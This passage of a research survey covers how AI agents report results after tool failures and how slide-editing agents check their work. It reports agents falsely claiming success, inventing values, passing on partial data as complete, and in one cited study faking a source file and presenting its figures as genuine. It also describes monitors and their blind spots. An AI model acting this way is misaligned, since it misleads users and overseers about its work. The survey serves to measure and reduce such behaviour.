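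The developers also measure something narrower than Advani does. They look for statements that misrepresent what the model did or what it knows about its work, while Advani counts any claim of completion after a failed task, whether or not the agent had reason to doubt it. Training a model to be honest should reduce misrepresentation. It will do little for an agent that overlooked four slides and sincerely reports that it changed them all, because the agent has to look at the slides to find the mistake.

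### What carries over to slides

None of these rates was measured on decks, and the estimates they give for decks are too far apart to be useful. Claude Code with Sonnet 5 failed 48 of the 183 tasks in DeckEdit-Bench. If it had claimed success after 36% of those failures, as the agents in tau2-bench did, users would have received about 17 false reports. At the 76% rate from AppWorld, they would have received about 36.

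These errors arise in the same way in deck editing, because a deck-editing agent also bases its closing message on tool replies that seldom contradict a claim of success. An agent that reads several slides, decides they are already correct and reports the job done behaves much like the AppWorld agents that looked up information and changed nothing.

False successes may make up a larger share of failed deck edits than of failed customer-service tasks. A customer-service agent often fails because it can't or isn't allowed to do what the customer wants, and it can say so and hand the customer to a colleague. An agent changing a font rarely faces such limits and has nobody to hand the deck to. When it fails without an error, it usually doesn't detect the failure. This is a guess based on the nature of the work, and nobody has tested it.

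Slides also make it harder to decide what counts as a false claim. A refund either reached the customer's card or it didn't, but "I've updated the body font" is mostly true if the font is right on 18 of 22 slides. Under strict scoring, EditPPT with Sonnet 5 failed a task because it shifted the table slightly, even though it added the "Status" column correctly. A method like Advani's would have labelled "The column has been added" a false success, though few users would agree.

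To measure false claims of success properly for decks, researchers would need to compare each statement in an agent's closing message with the slides it refers to. DeckEdit-Bench's slide-by-slide scores already provide most of the data needed. Researchers would also have to save the closing messages with the decks and record which slides each agent says it changed and whether it mentions any it left unfinished.

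## What do agents report after a tool has failed?

Advani's counts show how often agents claim success after a failure, but not what the agents could have known about the failure when they reported. Three studies from 2026 control for this by breaking a tool on purpose. When the tool's reply states that the call failed, agents usually report the failure, unless the user pushes them for an answer. When the reply looks like a success but contains bad data, agents often pass the bad data on. Most of the tasks in these studies involve looking something up or calculating it, and none involve editing slides.

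### The response envelope

A tool's reply usually has two parts. One holds the data the agent asked for. The other, the response envelope, holds fields about the call itself, such as a status or an error code. Suppose an agent asks a bank's system for an account balance and the system can't supply it. The tool might reply in either of these ways:

```json
{"status": "error", "code": 500}
```

```json
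{"status": "ok", "data": {"value": "#Zx!!"}}
```

The first failure is signalled, because the envelope marks the call as failed. The second is unsignalled, so the agent has to notice that "#Zx!!" is not a balance. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) uses the second reply as an example. An honest agent would tell the customer that the account service returned an unreadable value, while a dishonest one might invent a balance of $4,182.30 or report the balance as "#Zx!!".

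Developers often decide whether an agent is told that a tool failed. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the content field and error flag in a tool result for Claude are both optional, so a developer can return a result containing only the ID of the call.

The signal also has to reach the model, not just the program around it. In the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, the model receives tool errors but not protocol errors, as Model Context Protocol's *Errors* explains. *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors* (fredericbarthelet, 2025), a proposal to reclassify some errors, gives the example of an agent that tries to book a flight for a date in the past. If the booking tool raises a protocol error, the model doesn't receive the reason for the failure and may send the same date again. If the tool instead returns a result with the error flag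 set and a message that dates must be in the future, the model can correct the date.

### Replies marked "ok" with no usable value

Sethi and colleagues wrote 1,024 questions about fictional company systems, each asking for an exact value such as the stock of a product or the status of a flight. The model had to call a tool, but every call, including retries, returned the same unusable reply. The main model tested was Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025, and a larger Gemini model classified the answers.

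The main results cover the 688 questions that asked for something the tool was supposed to provide. With a typical instruction to base answers on the tool's output, 14.1% of the answers were dishonest, meaning that the model either gave a value the tool's reply couldn't support (96 answers) or invented a reason for withholding one (1 answer). The dishonesty rate was 10.2% with a neutral prompt and 24.7% with the prompt that comes with CrewAI, a framework for building agents.

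| What the tool returned | Status in the envelope | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | error | 0.0% |
| Timeout | error | 0.0% |
| Reply cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| Empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| Reply without the needed field | ok | 14.0% |
| Outdated or expired data | ok | 18.6% |
| Corrupted value | ok | 23.3% |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |

Sethi and colleagues conclude that the rate depends almost entirely on whether the tool signals the failure. The signal clearly matters, but the rate also varies widely among unsignalled failures. The model did worst when something else appeared in place of the correct value. Nothing appeared there in the two signalled failures, so the model may have done better on them partly because it had nothing to copy.

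Comparing an error with an empty result marked "ok" is a fairer test of the signal, since neither contains a value. The model answered dishonestly on 7 of 86 questions with an empty result and on none of the 172 with an error. This comparison is more relevant than the 45% figure to an edit that returns an empty reply.

The researchers then added an instruction that reduced dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.9%. Before answering, the model had to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED". It had to write FAILED if the tool had not returned a usable value, such as when it returned an error, an empty result or unreadable text. Two other instructions asked the model to check the tool's output but didn't give it a set way to report a failure. With those instructions, the rates were 4.5% and 6.5%.

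Sethi and colleagues attribute the difference to the named failure option. They read the prompts of nine agent frameworks, and none specifies what the model should do when a tool fails, so a model following them is told to answer but not when it may decline. The list of examples could also have helped, because it covers most of the failures in the benchmark.

The same instruction worked less well with other prompts. Adding it to CrewAI's prompt cut the rate from 28.3% to 6.1% on the half of the domains held out for testing. With the prompts of two other frameworks, the rate fell from 13.4% to 3.6% (LlamaIndex) and from 12.1% to 5.8% (smolagents).

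A monitoring program can also check for the status line, and should treat a missing one as a warning. Nearly half of the answers without a status line contained fabrications, while at least 99.7% of the answers marked FAILED were honest reports.

### Pressure from the user

Agents don't always report a tool's failure honestly, even when the error message is clear. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 100 tasks in which a tool had visibly failed, for example because an attachment was missing or a test program had crashed. In a fifth of the tasks, the user made a neutral request. In the others, the user suggested an expected answer, said the matter was urgent, forced a choice between answers or asked the model to conceal the failure.

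Six models answered every task twice under each of three sets of instructions. People scored all 3,600 responses.

| Outcome | No special instructions | Request for transparency | Evidence contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| False success | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
| Fabricated detail | 28.3% | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Useful response | 74.9% | 89.2% | 98.8% |

In the first three models tested (GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Nemotron Super 3), false success reached 85% on the forced-choice tasks but was near zero when the request was neutral, urgent or suggested an answer, so the 22.8% is not a rate for ordinary requests. Those models averaged 28.5% across all the tasks. Forced choices account for 17 of those percentage points, and requests to conceal the failure must account for most of the rest.

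A user can rule out the honest answer by accident. For example, "Reply only yes or no: did the tests pass?" leaves no way to say that the tests never ran. But the benchmark uses different tasks for each kind of pressure, so it can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the task.

The request for transparency prohibits the model from claiming to have seen, checked, calculated or completed something without support. It also asks the model to disclose what it couldn't do and suggest a next step. The evidence contract requires the response to have four fields: STATUS, EVIDENCE, LIMITATION and NEXT ACTION. After a test program crashes, a model might fill them in like this:

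- STATUS: Blocked.
- EVIDENCE: The test program stopped before it ran any tests.
- LIMITATION: I don't know whether the code passes.
- NEXT ACTION: Install the missing package and run the tests again.

To claim that the tests had passed, a model would have to write something under EVIDENCE in the contract, and a failed call provides nothing to put there. With the contract, every model had a false-success rate of 2% or less. The request for transparency worked less consistently, reducing the rate from 34% to 3% for Claude Sonnet 5 but only from 26.5% to 20.5% for Nemotron Super 3.

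Zhu and colleagues changed the wording, the rules and the layout at once, so their results can't show which part of the contract caused the difference. The people scoring the responses could also recognise the contract by its headings, and the researchers don't report a second round of scoring that might reveal a bias.

### Silent ingestion

In both of those studies, the task was impossible once the tool failed. But in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave agents 30 tasks that they could still complete another way. The agents worked with real files, databases and a local web server. At a chosen point in each run, a tool failed in one of nine ways, such as denying access, timing out or returning only part of the data. The researchers then compared the agent's final answer with the correct one.

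| Agent's model | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |

DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed similar numbers of tasks, but Haiku fabricated an answer in about half of its failed runs, compared with about a sixth for DeepSeek.

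Partial data caused the most fabrication, at 38.3% of runs. In one run, an agent had to add up a company's revenue, but the tool returned only half of the rows. The agent added those rows correctly but reported the result, $32,000, as the total "across all rows", when the correct total was $48,750.

Kaynar and colleagues call this silent ingestion. The agent accepts bad data the first time it sees it, without retrying or reporting a problem, and bases its answer on it. The 38.3% probably understates the risk, because the fault had no effect on the data in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred. If all the fabrications came from the other runs, the rate there was 56%.

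When a call kept failing visibly and the agent tried it three or more times, the agent fabricated an answer in only 7% of runs and reported a failure in 82%. After receiving partial or malformed data, by contrast, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs.

To test whether the data led agents to fabricate, the researchers kept the point of failure the same and varied what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned partial data, 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when it returned a message that the data was unavailable.

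Agents fabricated in 17.3% of runs when they could reason before each action and 25.6% when they couldn't, though they completed just as many tasks either way. Telling agents to report unavailable data and never make up a value reduced fabrication to 13.7%, but it didn't help with partial data, presumably because the agents didn't realise that anything was missing.

An agent may also notice the problem and hide it. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes document tasks in which agents couldn't obtain the file they needed. Some took figures from a different local file and presented them as coming from the requested one. Others wrote a fake report, saved it under the requested name and then read it as if it were genuine. A file with the right name therefore doesn't prove that the agent found the right source. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common the behaviour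 is.

### What the monitor changed

Kaynar and colleagues added a second, stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to watch the agent's work. Once an error had appeared, this monitor reviewed each step and could send the agent advice. Before the agent delivered its answer, the answer also had to go through a series of checks:

1. If the answer was a total, count or average, a program recalculated it from the rows the agent had retrieved.
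2. For other answers, a program looked for the stated values in the tools' output and objected if none of them appeared there.
3. If the answer contained no value to check, the agent had to restate it.
4. The monitor model checked whether the answer addressed the question that the user had asked.

After an objection, the agent could revise its answer once. An earlier version of the check just asked a model whether the answer was fabricated. That version raised 118 objections, including 46 to wrong answers and 39 to correct ones.

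With the full monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. The monitor made 6.4 model calls per run on average, in addition to the agent's 11 steps.

It helped least with silent ingestion, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The step-by-step review starts when there is an error, and a shortened table doesn't produce one. The final checks don't catch the problem either, because if a total was calculated from half the rows, the program that recalculates it uses the same rows and gets the same wrong total. To find the mistake, the program would need the expected number of rows.

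### Do the studies agree?

In all three studies, the content of a failed tool's reply had a large effect on what the agent reported. The rates of dishonest answers after visible failures differed, and much of the difference came from the type of task. Dishonest answers were absent or very rare after signalled errors in Sethi and colleagues' test and after neutral requests in Zhu and colleagues'. In the third study, agents still fabricated in 16% of runs after a plain message that the data was unavailable. Those agents could try other files and databases, and the fabrication count included answers taken from the wrong one and ordinary arithmetic mistakes.

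Tool replies that were cut off led to very few dishonest answers in one study but to more than any other fault in another. In the first study, the cut removed the only value the user wanted, so the model could detect that it was missing. In the second, the remaining rows looked like a complete table. A deck-editing agent that reads only the first part of a slide usually faces the same problem as in the second study, because it receives readable text with no sign that there is more.

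How a study defines fabrication can affect its results even more than the type of task does. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-4o, with tool replies that had a success code but contained little or no data, and classed 56.6% of the responses as fabrications. In one of these, the tool returned a null value and the agent told the user that there seemed to be no profile data for the requested ID. In a response classed as honest, the agent said that it was unable to retrieve the profile and that the data might not be available. The distinction is reasonable, because the first response presents a technical fault as a fact about the records, but many users would hardly notice it.

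| Study | What the tool returned | Could the agent still finish? | What counted against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sethi and colleagues | Errors, and bad replies marked "ok" | No | An unsupported value or a false reason for withholding one |
| Zhu and colleagues | Visible failures | No | An unsupported claim of success, with fabricated details counted separately |
| Kaynar and colleagues | Errors, and partial or malformed data | Yes | Any wrong or unsupported answer |
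| Singh | Bad replies with a success code | No | Treating the reply as real, including reports that no data exists |

Singh also found that adding an instruction to protect privacy and confidential information can produce a different kind of false report. With the instruction, 15 of 380 responses blamed a non-existent policy, compared with 1 of 396 without it. Most of the 15 concerned medical records. A user who gets such a response believes that access is forbidden and has no reason to report a broken tool.

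### Does honest reporting cost completed tasks?

Two of the studies don't show whether models would still report success when the tool works, because none of their tasks could be completed. A model that wrote FAILED after every call would get a perfect score in Sethi and colleagues' test but be useless in practice. Similarly, the useful-response rate of 98.8% with the evidence contract shows only that models can be helpful about a blocked task.

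On tasks that agents could complete, the instruction never to make up a value lowered the share of correct answers only slightly, from 45.6% to 44.9%. With the monitor, three of the four agents completed more of these tasks. The fourth, Claude Haiku, fabricated 6.9 percentage points less often, but its share of correct answers fell by 5.7 points. Some of this loss may come from errors in the monitor, which misinterpreted some tasks when recalculating answers and rejected correct ones.

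A fourth study, *RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), is closer to editing because it covers actions rather than lookups. It tested commands that ask a question before they act, such as whether to delete a file. The program that runs an agent's commands often provides no way to answer. Of 156 such commands, 18 skipped the requested action when they got no answer and still reported success with exit code 0.

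The researchers built a tool, Receipt, that shows the agent which program is waiting and what it is waiting for. They tested it with five older open models on 15 tasks where an unanswered question affected the result. Over 225 runs, completed tasks rose from 153 to 176 and false claims of success fell from 34 to 9.

Receipt also changes how the commands run, so Yang and colleagues made a stricter comparison between two versions that both detected and stopped waiting programs. One version briefly told the agent that the command had been interrupted, while the other also explained why. With the explanation, agents completed 174 tasks instead of 161 and made 8 false claims instead of 20. Honesty and completion improved together because an agent that knows what went wrong can often fix it.

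### Adding the missing information to an empty reply

Suppose an agent working on the body-font request sends Google Slides a single call with 19 updates. Eighteen of them change the body text on a slide, one changes the header on slide 7 by mistake, and the agent has overlooked four slides. Google accepts the call and returns this:

```json
{"presentationId": "deck-1",
 "replies": [{}, {}, {}, {}, {}, {}, {}, {}, {}, {},
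             {}, {}, {}, {}, {}, {}, {}, {}, {}],
 "writeControl": {"requiredRevisionId": "rev-52"}}
```

According to Google, the last line gives the deck's revision ID after the update. The ID identifies the new version but doesn't show what is in it.

The studies' remedies need some adjustment here because an empty result always meant a failure in their tests, but a successful font change in Google Slides also produces an empty reply. An agent given the retrieval_status instruction word for word might report FAILED after every correct edit. A better remedy would be to give the agent a reply that contains the missing information.

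The developer could wrap Google's call in a tool that sends the updates, reads the whole deck again and compares it with a copy from before the edit. The tool would then return something like this:

```json
{
  "status": "incomplete",
  "updates_accepted": 19,
  "slides_with_body_text": 22,
  "slides_in_times_new_roman": 18,
  "body_text_in_other_fonts": [
    {"slide": 4, "font": "Arial"},
    {"slide": 11, "font": "Arial"},
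    {"slide": 16, "font": "Arial"},
    {"slide": 23, "font": "Arial", "note": "may be a caption"}
  ],
  "other_changes": [
    {"slide": 7, "shape": "header", "property": "font"}
  ],
  "not_checked": ["text overflow", "overlapping shapes"]
}
```

The tool has to search the whole deck, because checking only the slides the agent had edited would reveal nothing wrong with the body text. It should also report the expected number of slides, which the agent lacked when it added up only half of a revenue table.

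Sethi and colleagues tested only the statuses "ok" and "error", so nobody knows how well "incomplete" works. Marking the whole call as an error would send a stronger signal, but the agent might then repeat all of it. Repeating a font change does no harm, but repeating a call that inserts a slide would leave two copies of that slide in the deck.

With this reply, the agent can correct slides 4, 11 and 16 and restore the header on slide 7. After another check, it could use the four fields of the evidence contract to write its final report:

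> The task isn't quite finished. The body text is in Times New Roman on 21 of 22 slides. I left the text under the photograph on slide 23 in Arial because it could be body text or a caption. After the last change, I read the fonts on every slide and compared the deck with the original, and nothing else has changed. I haven't looked at images of the slides, so some text may no longer fit its box. Could you check for that, and tell me whether to change slide 23?

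The user now knows which slide needs a decision and what the agent didn't check. The report can still be wrong, because an agent could claim to have read the fonts without doing so. Sethi and colleagues found responses in which the model correctly wrote FAILED and then gave a false explanation. It is safer for the program that runs the agent to fill in the evidence field from the result of the last check.

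## What does looking at the rendered slides add?

In the example above, the agent told the user that it hadn't looked at images of the slides and that some text might no longer fit. Whether it should have looked depends on the kind of work. DeepPresenter, which builds decks from scratch, made better decks when it could inspect its work, though only a small part of the gain was in how the slides looked. When EditPPT edited existing decks, fewer than 4% of the visibly changed slides had a new defect, so its designers leave the visual check off. Models that check images also miss defects, raise false alarms and sometimes damage a good slide while trying to repair it.

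### An agent that can see its own slides

*DEEPPRESENTER* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that an agent works on code while the audience sees slides, and many defects appear only when software turns the code into a slide. In the DeepPresenter system, an agent called the Researcher gathers material and writes a manuscript. A second agent, the Presenter, turns the manuscript into slides, each a separate HTML file.

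The Presenter has a tool called inspect, which opens the HTML file in a background browser and returns an image of the slide. The model looks for visible defects, writes down what it intends to change, edits the file and can inspect the slide again. The Researcher's version of the tool reports the manuscript's slide count and language and whether the image files exist, but it returns no image.

Zheng and colleagues tested the system on 128 tasks, with and without this kind of checking. They used Gemini 3 Pro and DeepPresenter-9B, a much smaller model they had trained for the purpose.

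| Model | Inspection | Constraints | Content | Style | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | On | 4.70 | 4.25 | 4.37 | 4.44 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Off | 4.52 | 4.15 | 4.31 | 4.32 |
| DeepPresenter-9B | On | 4.77 | 3.52 | 4.29 | 4.19 |
| DeepPresenter-9B | Off | 4.21 | 3.23 | 4.01 | 3.82 |

All scores are out of 5. For the constraints score, a rule-based program measured the share of the user's requirements for slide count, language and aspect ratio that the deck met. GPT-5 rated content and style.

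Some of the benefit of inspection probably came from reading facts about the manuscript, and the test doesn't separate this from the effect of seeing the slides. Turning inspection off lowered the style score least, by only 0.06 with Gemini 3 Pro, which could easily be chance. That score should have fallen most if the benefit came mainly from seeing the slides. About half of the total loss with each model was in the constraints score. The Researcher's version of the tool reports how many slides the deck has, which an image of one slide can't show.

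The small model's average fell three times as far as Gemini's, and its style score fell by 0.28. A weaker model may make more visual mistakes for the tool to catch. The small model had also learned from runs in which Gemini used the tool, so it may have come to depend on it.

### Should the agent that made the slide also judge it?

An agent can look at a slide with an obvious defect and accept it. In 2024, Stechly and colleagues described the limits of language models in checking their own work on reasoning and planning tasks. Because of the same concern, Anthropic's older PPTX instructions required a separate subagent to inspect the slide images.

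Zheng and colleagues added a separate critic while producing the training runs for their small model. Each time the agent inspected its work, the critic received the result and the file. It listed defects and suggested changes, which the system inserted into the agent's notes. Both were Gemini 3 Pro, so the critic was no more capable than the agent, but it had a fresh conversation and its own instructions for reviewing.

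On the same 300 runs, the critic flagged 308 layout problems, such as overlapping elements, while the agent flagged 212 when it checked its own work. The critic flagged 101 rendering problems, such as blank slides, and the agent flagged 43.

A higher count of flags doesn't prove that the critic found more real defects. A model told to look for problems will probably report some that don't exist, and many of the 96 additional layout flags could be matters of taste. The gap in rendering problems is more convincing, because people would rarely disagree about whether a slide is blank.

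The training results give the critic some indirect support. Zheng and colleagues trained one copy of a small model on 300 runs with the critic and another on 300 runs without it. The average score rose from 3.82 before training to 4.02 for the first copy and 3.94 for the second. If most of the critic's extra flags had been wrong, the runs with it would probably have been worse training data. But the difference of 0.08 is small, and it measures how much the critic helps with training, not how much it helps with checking a user's deck.

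DeepPresenter doesn't use the critic when it works for a user. Zheng and colleagues say this is partly because of the extra cost and partly because the agent may read the critic's advice without following it, which accounted for 11.2% of the failed training runs.

Some decks still had serious quality problems after both the agent and the critic had reviewed them. Of 1,024 training tasks, 802 produced a run that passed the researchers' filters. Quality problems such as overlapping elements or broken images caused 43% of the failures, or about 95 decks if each task had one run.

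### How often does an edit spoil the look of a slide?

Kim and colleagues examined the slides that EditPPT had edited in two runs of DeckEdit-Bench, one with gpt-6-luna and one with gpt-6-sol. Of the 3,615 edited slides, 3,149 looked different afterwards. One of the researchers compared each of these with the original, using images that marked the changed areas. A student then checked all the labels and discussed any disagreements with the researcher.

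Serious defects appeared on 121 slides, but five of those had the same defect before the edit, so 116 slides (3.7%) had a new one. This count excludes another 167 slides that were still easy to read but that a viewer would probably want improved. Including them would raise the share to about 9%, which may be the more relevant figure for someone sending the deck to a client.

To test whether other people would notice the defects without the markings, Kim and colleagues showed two raters 88 of the 116 slides, mixed with 30 clean ones. One rater confirmed 50 of the defects and the other 66, and they flagged one and two of the clean slides. Between them, they confirmed 72 different defects. The defects they missed often involved a page number, a footer or a web address.

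Visual defects were also rare in tasks that the scoring program counted as complete. In each run, six of these tasks had a slide with a new defect. Counting those tasks as failures would lower EditPPT's completion rate from 73.8% to 70.5% with gpt-6-luna and from 74.9% to 71.6% with gpt-6-sol.

Kim and colleagues leave the visual check off because edits seldom break a slide's appearance and each check needs a rendered image and a model call. Their results don't fully support that choice. Visual defects affected six tasks in each run. EditPPT with gpt-6-luna also lost six tasks when the researchers turned off the validation loop that rereads each edited slide, and they consider that loop worth running. A visual check would have to find and repair the defects in all six tasks to help as much, and the repairs described below suggest that it would not.

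At a rate of 3.7% per slide, the 22 slides changed in the body-font request would include 0.8 defective slides on average. But visual defects probably cluster, like EditPPT's other errors. In one task, EditPPT added page numbers that overlapped the body text on at least three slides in the same run. An agent that looked at one of those slides could have noticed the mistake before checking the rest.

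The audit covers only EditPPT. Agents that can't measure text as EditPPT does may cause more visible defects.

### Building a deck and editing one

The difference between building and editing explains part of the apparent disagreement. An agent that builds a slide chooses the position and size of everything on it, and any of those choices can make items overlap. An agent that edits a slide starts from a layout a person has already arranged. If it only recolours a title, it can make the text hard to read but can't make it overflow its box.

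Defects are common when agents lay out whole slides. *PPTBench* (2026) had coding agents rebuild slides from a reference. Among the results that passed its basic checks, text wrapped onto an unexpected line in 1,864 combinations of model and task, ran outside its box in 658, and overlapped part of a diagram in 379. These counts don't give a rate per slide, so they can't be compared directly with EditPPT's 3.7%.

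Some edits, like building a slide, require fitting content into the available space. When EditPPT translated a 49-slide lecture from Korean into English, the longer text on slide 40 ran into the picture below it. An added page number or summary box also needs free space. There is therefore more reason to look at the rendered slides after a translation than after a change of colour.

The two studies also disagree less than they appear to. DeepPresenter's style score barely changed with Gemini 3 Pro, which fits the finding that a strong system needs few visual corrections. The critic's 308 flags came from drafts that the agent could still improve, while Kim and colleagues counted defects on finished slides.

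A direct test would compare the same editing agent on the same tasks with and without the visual check. In the closest available comparison, Ofengenden and colleagues tested PPTPilot with and without up to three rounds of checking and correction. With these rounds, its score for following the request rose from 2.36 to 2.84 out of 5, and its visual score rose from 2.69 to 3.21. But the rounds check both the edited file and its appearance, so the gain can't be credited to the visual check alone.

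*SLIDEFORGE* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also leaves the question open. It describes an agent that restyles and edits existing decks. After making changes, the agent renders the deck and checks for overflow, broken alignment, missing elements and damage to protected content. It then traces each problem to an object in the file and repairs only that part. While restyling five decks of six slides each, it made an average of three corrections per deck, so the check often led to changes. But the researchers compared SlideForge with other systems, not with a version that skipped the check. They also warn that a mistaken verdict from the checking model can carry over into later steps.

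Repairing slides without looking at the results can make them worse. *ReDeck* (2026) describes a system that turns documents into slides. In one example, a new deck had 24 issues. After a round of repairs based on written criticism, with no new images, it had 31, because the changes had caused more overflow and crowding. The system normally renders the slide after each small edit and checks for new defects before it continues. The example was chosen to illustrate the method, so it doesn't show how often such repairs make a deck worse.

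### How well do models see defects?

*VLM-SlideEval* (Kang, Bao and Goswami, 2025) tested how accurately models read slides from images. Five model configurations, including GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5, were given images of slides from 100 decks and asked to list every element with its position, text and formatting. The correct answers came from the PowerPoint files and from PowerPoint itself.

The models did best on wording, with scores of up to 0.78 out of 1. They were much less precise about position. To measure this, Kang and colleagues compared the box that the model predicted with the real one:

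overlap = shared area ÷ total area covered by the two boxes

The best model averaged 0.45, where 1 is an exact match, so it is too imprecise to judge whether a label has moved by a few points.

The models' accuracy in naming the font ranged from 0.17 to 0.42. An agent that used images like these to check the body-font request would often be wrong, though its task would be easier than the models' because it would only need to decide whether the text is in Times New Roman, not identify the font. Reading the font's name from the object model is still safer.

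Kang and colleagues also damaged 234 slides by controlled amounts, for example by moving boxes or changing font sizes, and asked the models to rate them. When the damage to the layout increased by one step, the models' ratings on a five-point scale wrongly improved 5% to 13% of the time. A low error rate here doesn't show that a model is reliable, because a model that gave every slide the same rating would never make this mistake. On a 100-point scale, where ties are less likely, ratings improved after 27% to 38% of the steps. The models seem able to tell a badly damaged slide from a good one but are less reliable on small differences.

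These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. In EditPPT's audit, Kim and colleagues report that gpt-6-luna flagged 69 of the 88 defects shown to the two raters, slightly more than either rater confirmed. But a model that flagged every slide would have caught all 88, so the figure is useful only if we also know how many clean slides gpt-6-luna flagged by mistake.

### Why a validator with 93% accuracy raises so many false alarms

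Kim and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-9B, to compare a slide before and after an edit, decide whether the edit had caused a serious visual defect, and propose a repair if it had. They made the training examples by editing slides from public decks, mostly by lengthening text, enlarging fonts or adding text boxes and page numbers. A person confirmed every example.

On 497 edits from decks the model hadn't seen in training, its accuracy rose from about 0.60 before training to 0.932 afterward. About 56% of the full set of examples have a defect, so if the 497 edits have a similar mix, always answering "defective" would be right about as often as the model was before training.

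Real edits have far fewer defects. Suppose the validator is right 93.2% of the time on both defective and clean slides, and it checks 1,000 slides of which 37 have a new defect, as in EditPPT's audit. It would then raise this many alarms:

- Correct alarms: 0.932 × 37 ≈ 34
- False alarms: 0.068 × 963 ≈ 65

The validator would miss only two or three defects, but about two of every three alarms would be false. A user could quickly dismiss 65 false alarms among 1,000 slides, but they are more of a problem if each one triggers an automatic repair. The validator's accuracy on real edits could also differ from its accuracy on the synthetic ones.

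Kim and colleagues selected 40 slides as illustrations, all with easily visible results from the validator's repair, so the numbers aren't success rates.

| Slide before the repair | Result | Slides |
|---|---|---|
| Defective | Defect removed | 20 |
| Defective | Defect reduced | 6 |
| Defective | No improvement | 10 |
| Defective | Slide made worse | 1 |
| Clean | Unchanged | 1 |
| Clean | Damaged | 2 |

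The validator repaired these slides in only two ways, reducing a font size in 31 cases and moving or resizing a shape in the other nine. Moving a page number away from the body text often worked, as did shrinking text that overflowed its box. On a slide with black text in a dark box, the validator made the text smaller, although the text needed a different colour. On another slide, it tried to reduce the font size of a picture, which has no text.

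A repair can also undo part of what the user asked for. If the user wants every caption at 14 points and one no longer fits, shrinking it to 12 fixes the overflow but leaves that caption at the wrong size. After a visual repair, the agent has to read the formatting again, or at least tell the user what it changed.

### What judges miss without the file differences

In PPTArena, Ofengenden and colleagues ran their usual pair of judge models without the file differences, which list what an edit changed. They also tried a single judge that received everything.

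| Judges | Following the request | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges, with file differences | 2.36 | 2.40 |
| Two judges, without file differences | 3.76 | 4.54 |
| One judge with all the information | 2.31 | 4.26 |

Scores for following the request were 1.4 points higher when the judges didn't have the file differences. The single judge, which had them, scored this about as strictly as the normal pair. This makes sense because a slide can look finished even when a requested change is missing or in the wrong place.

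The visual scores are harder to interpret. The visual judge's score rose from 2.40 to 4.54 when the file differences were removed, even though that judge is supposed to receive only images. The single judge scored appearance almost as high, and it did have the differences. Something other than the differences must have influenced these scores.

A lower score isn't necessarily more accurate, either. Twenty-five people rated PPTPilot's work on about a tenth of the cases without knowing which agent had produced it. They gave it 3.86 for following the request and 3.81 for visual quality, closer to the lenient judges' scores than to the strict ones. Those cases may have been easier than the full set, and people can also miss changes that are visible only in the file. The normal judges' scores did correlate with the human ones, at 0.72 for following the request and 0.81 for visual quality. The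 strict scores are therefore better for comparing decks than for deciding whether a deck is good enough to send.

### When to look

Checks that take little compute can come before visual review. In *SeaSlides* (2026), the agent fixes errors reported by the software that builds the slides, then runs scripts that check for blank pages and signs of overflow. It looks at images only after these checks pass. This avoids spending compute on a visual review of a deck that the agent already knows is broken. An error message also usually identifies the fault more precisely than an image does.

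For the body-font request, the agent could first read the fonts and compare the deck with the original, correct the slides it missed, and then render all 22. If 22 images are too many to inspect, it could start with the slides where text nearly fills its box or the box has a dark background. Times New Roman and Arial take up different amounts of space, so a line that barely fit before may now break in a different place.
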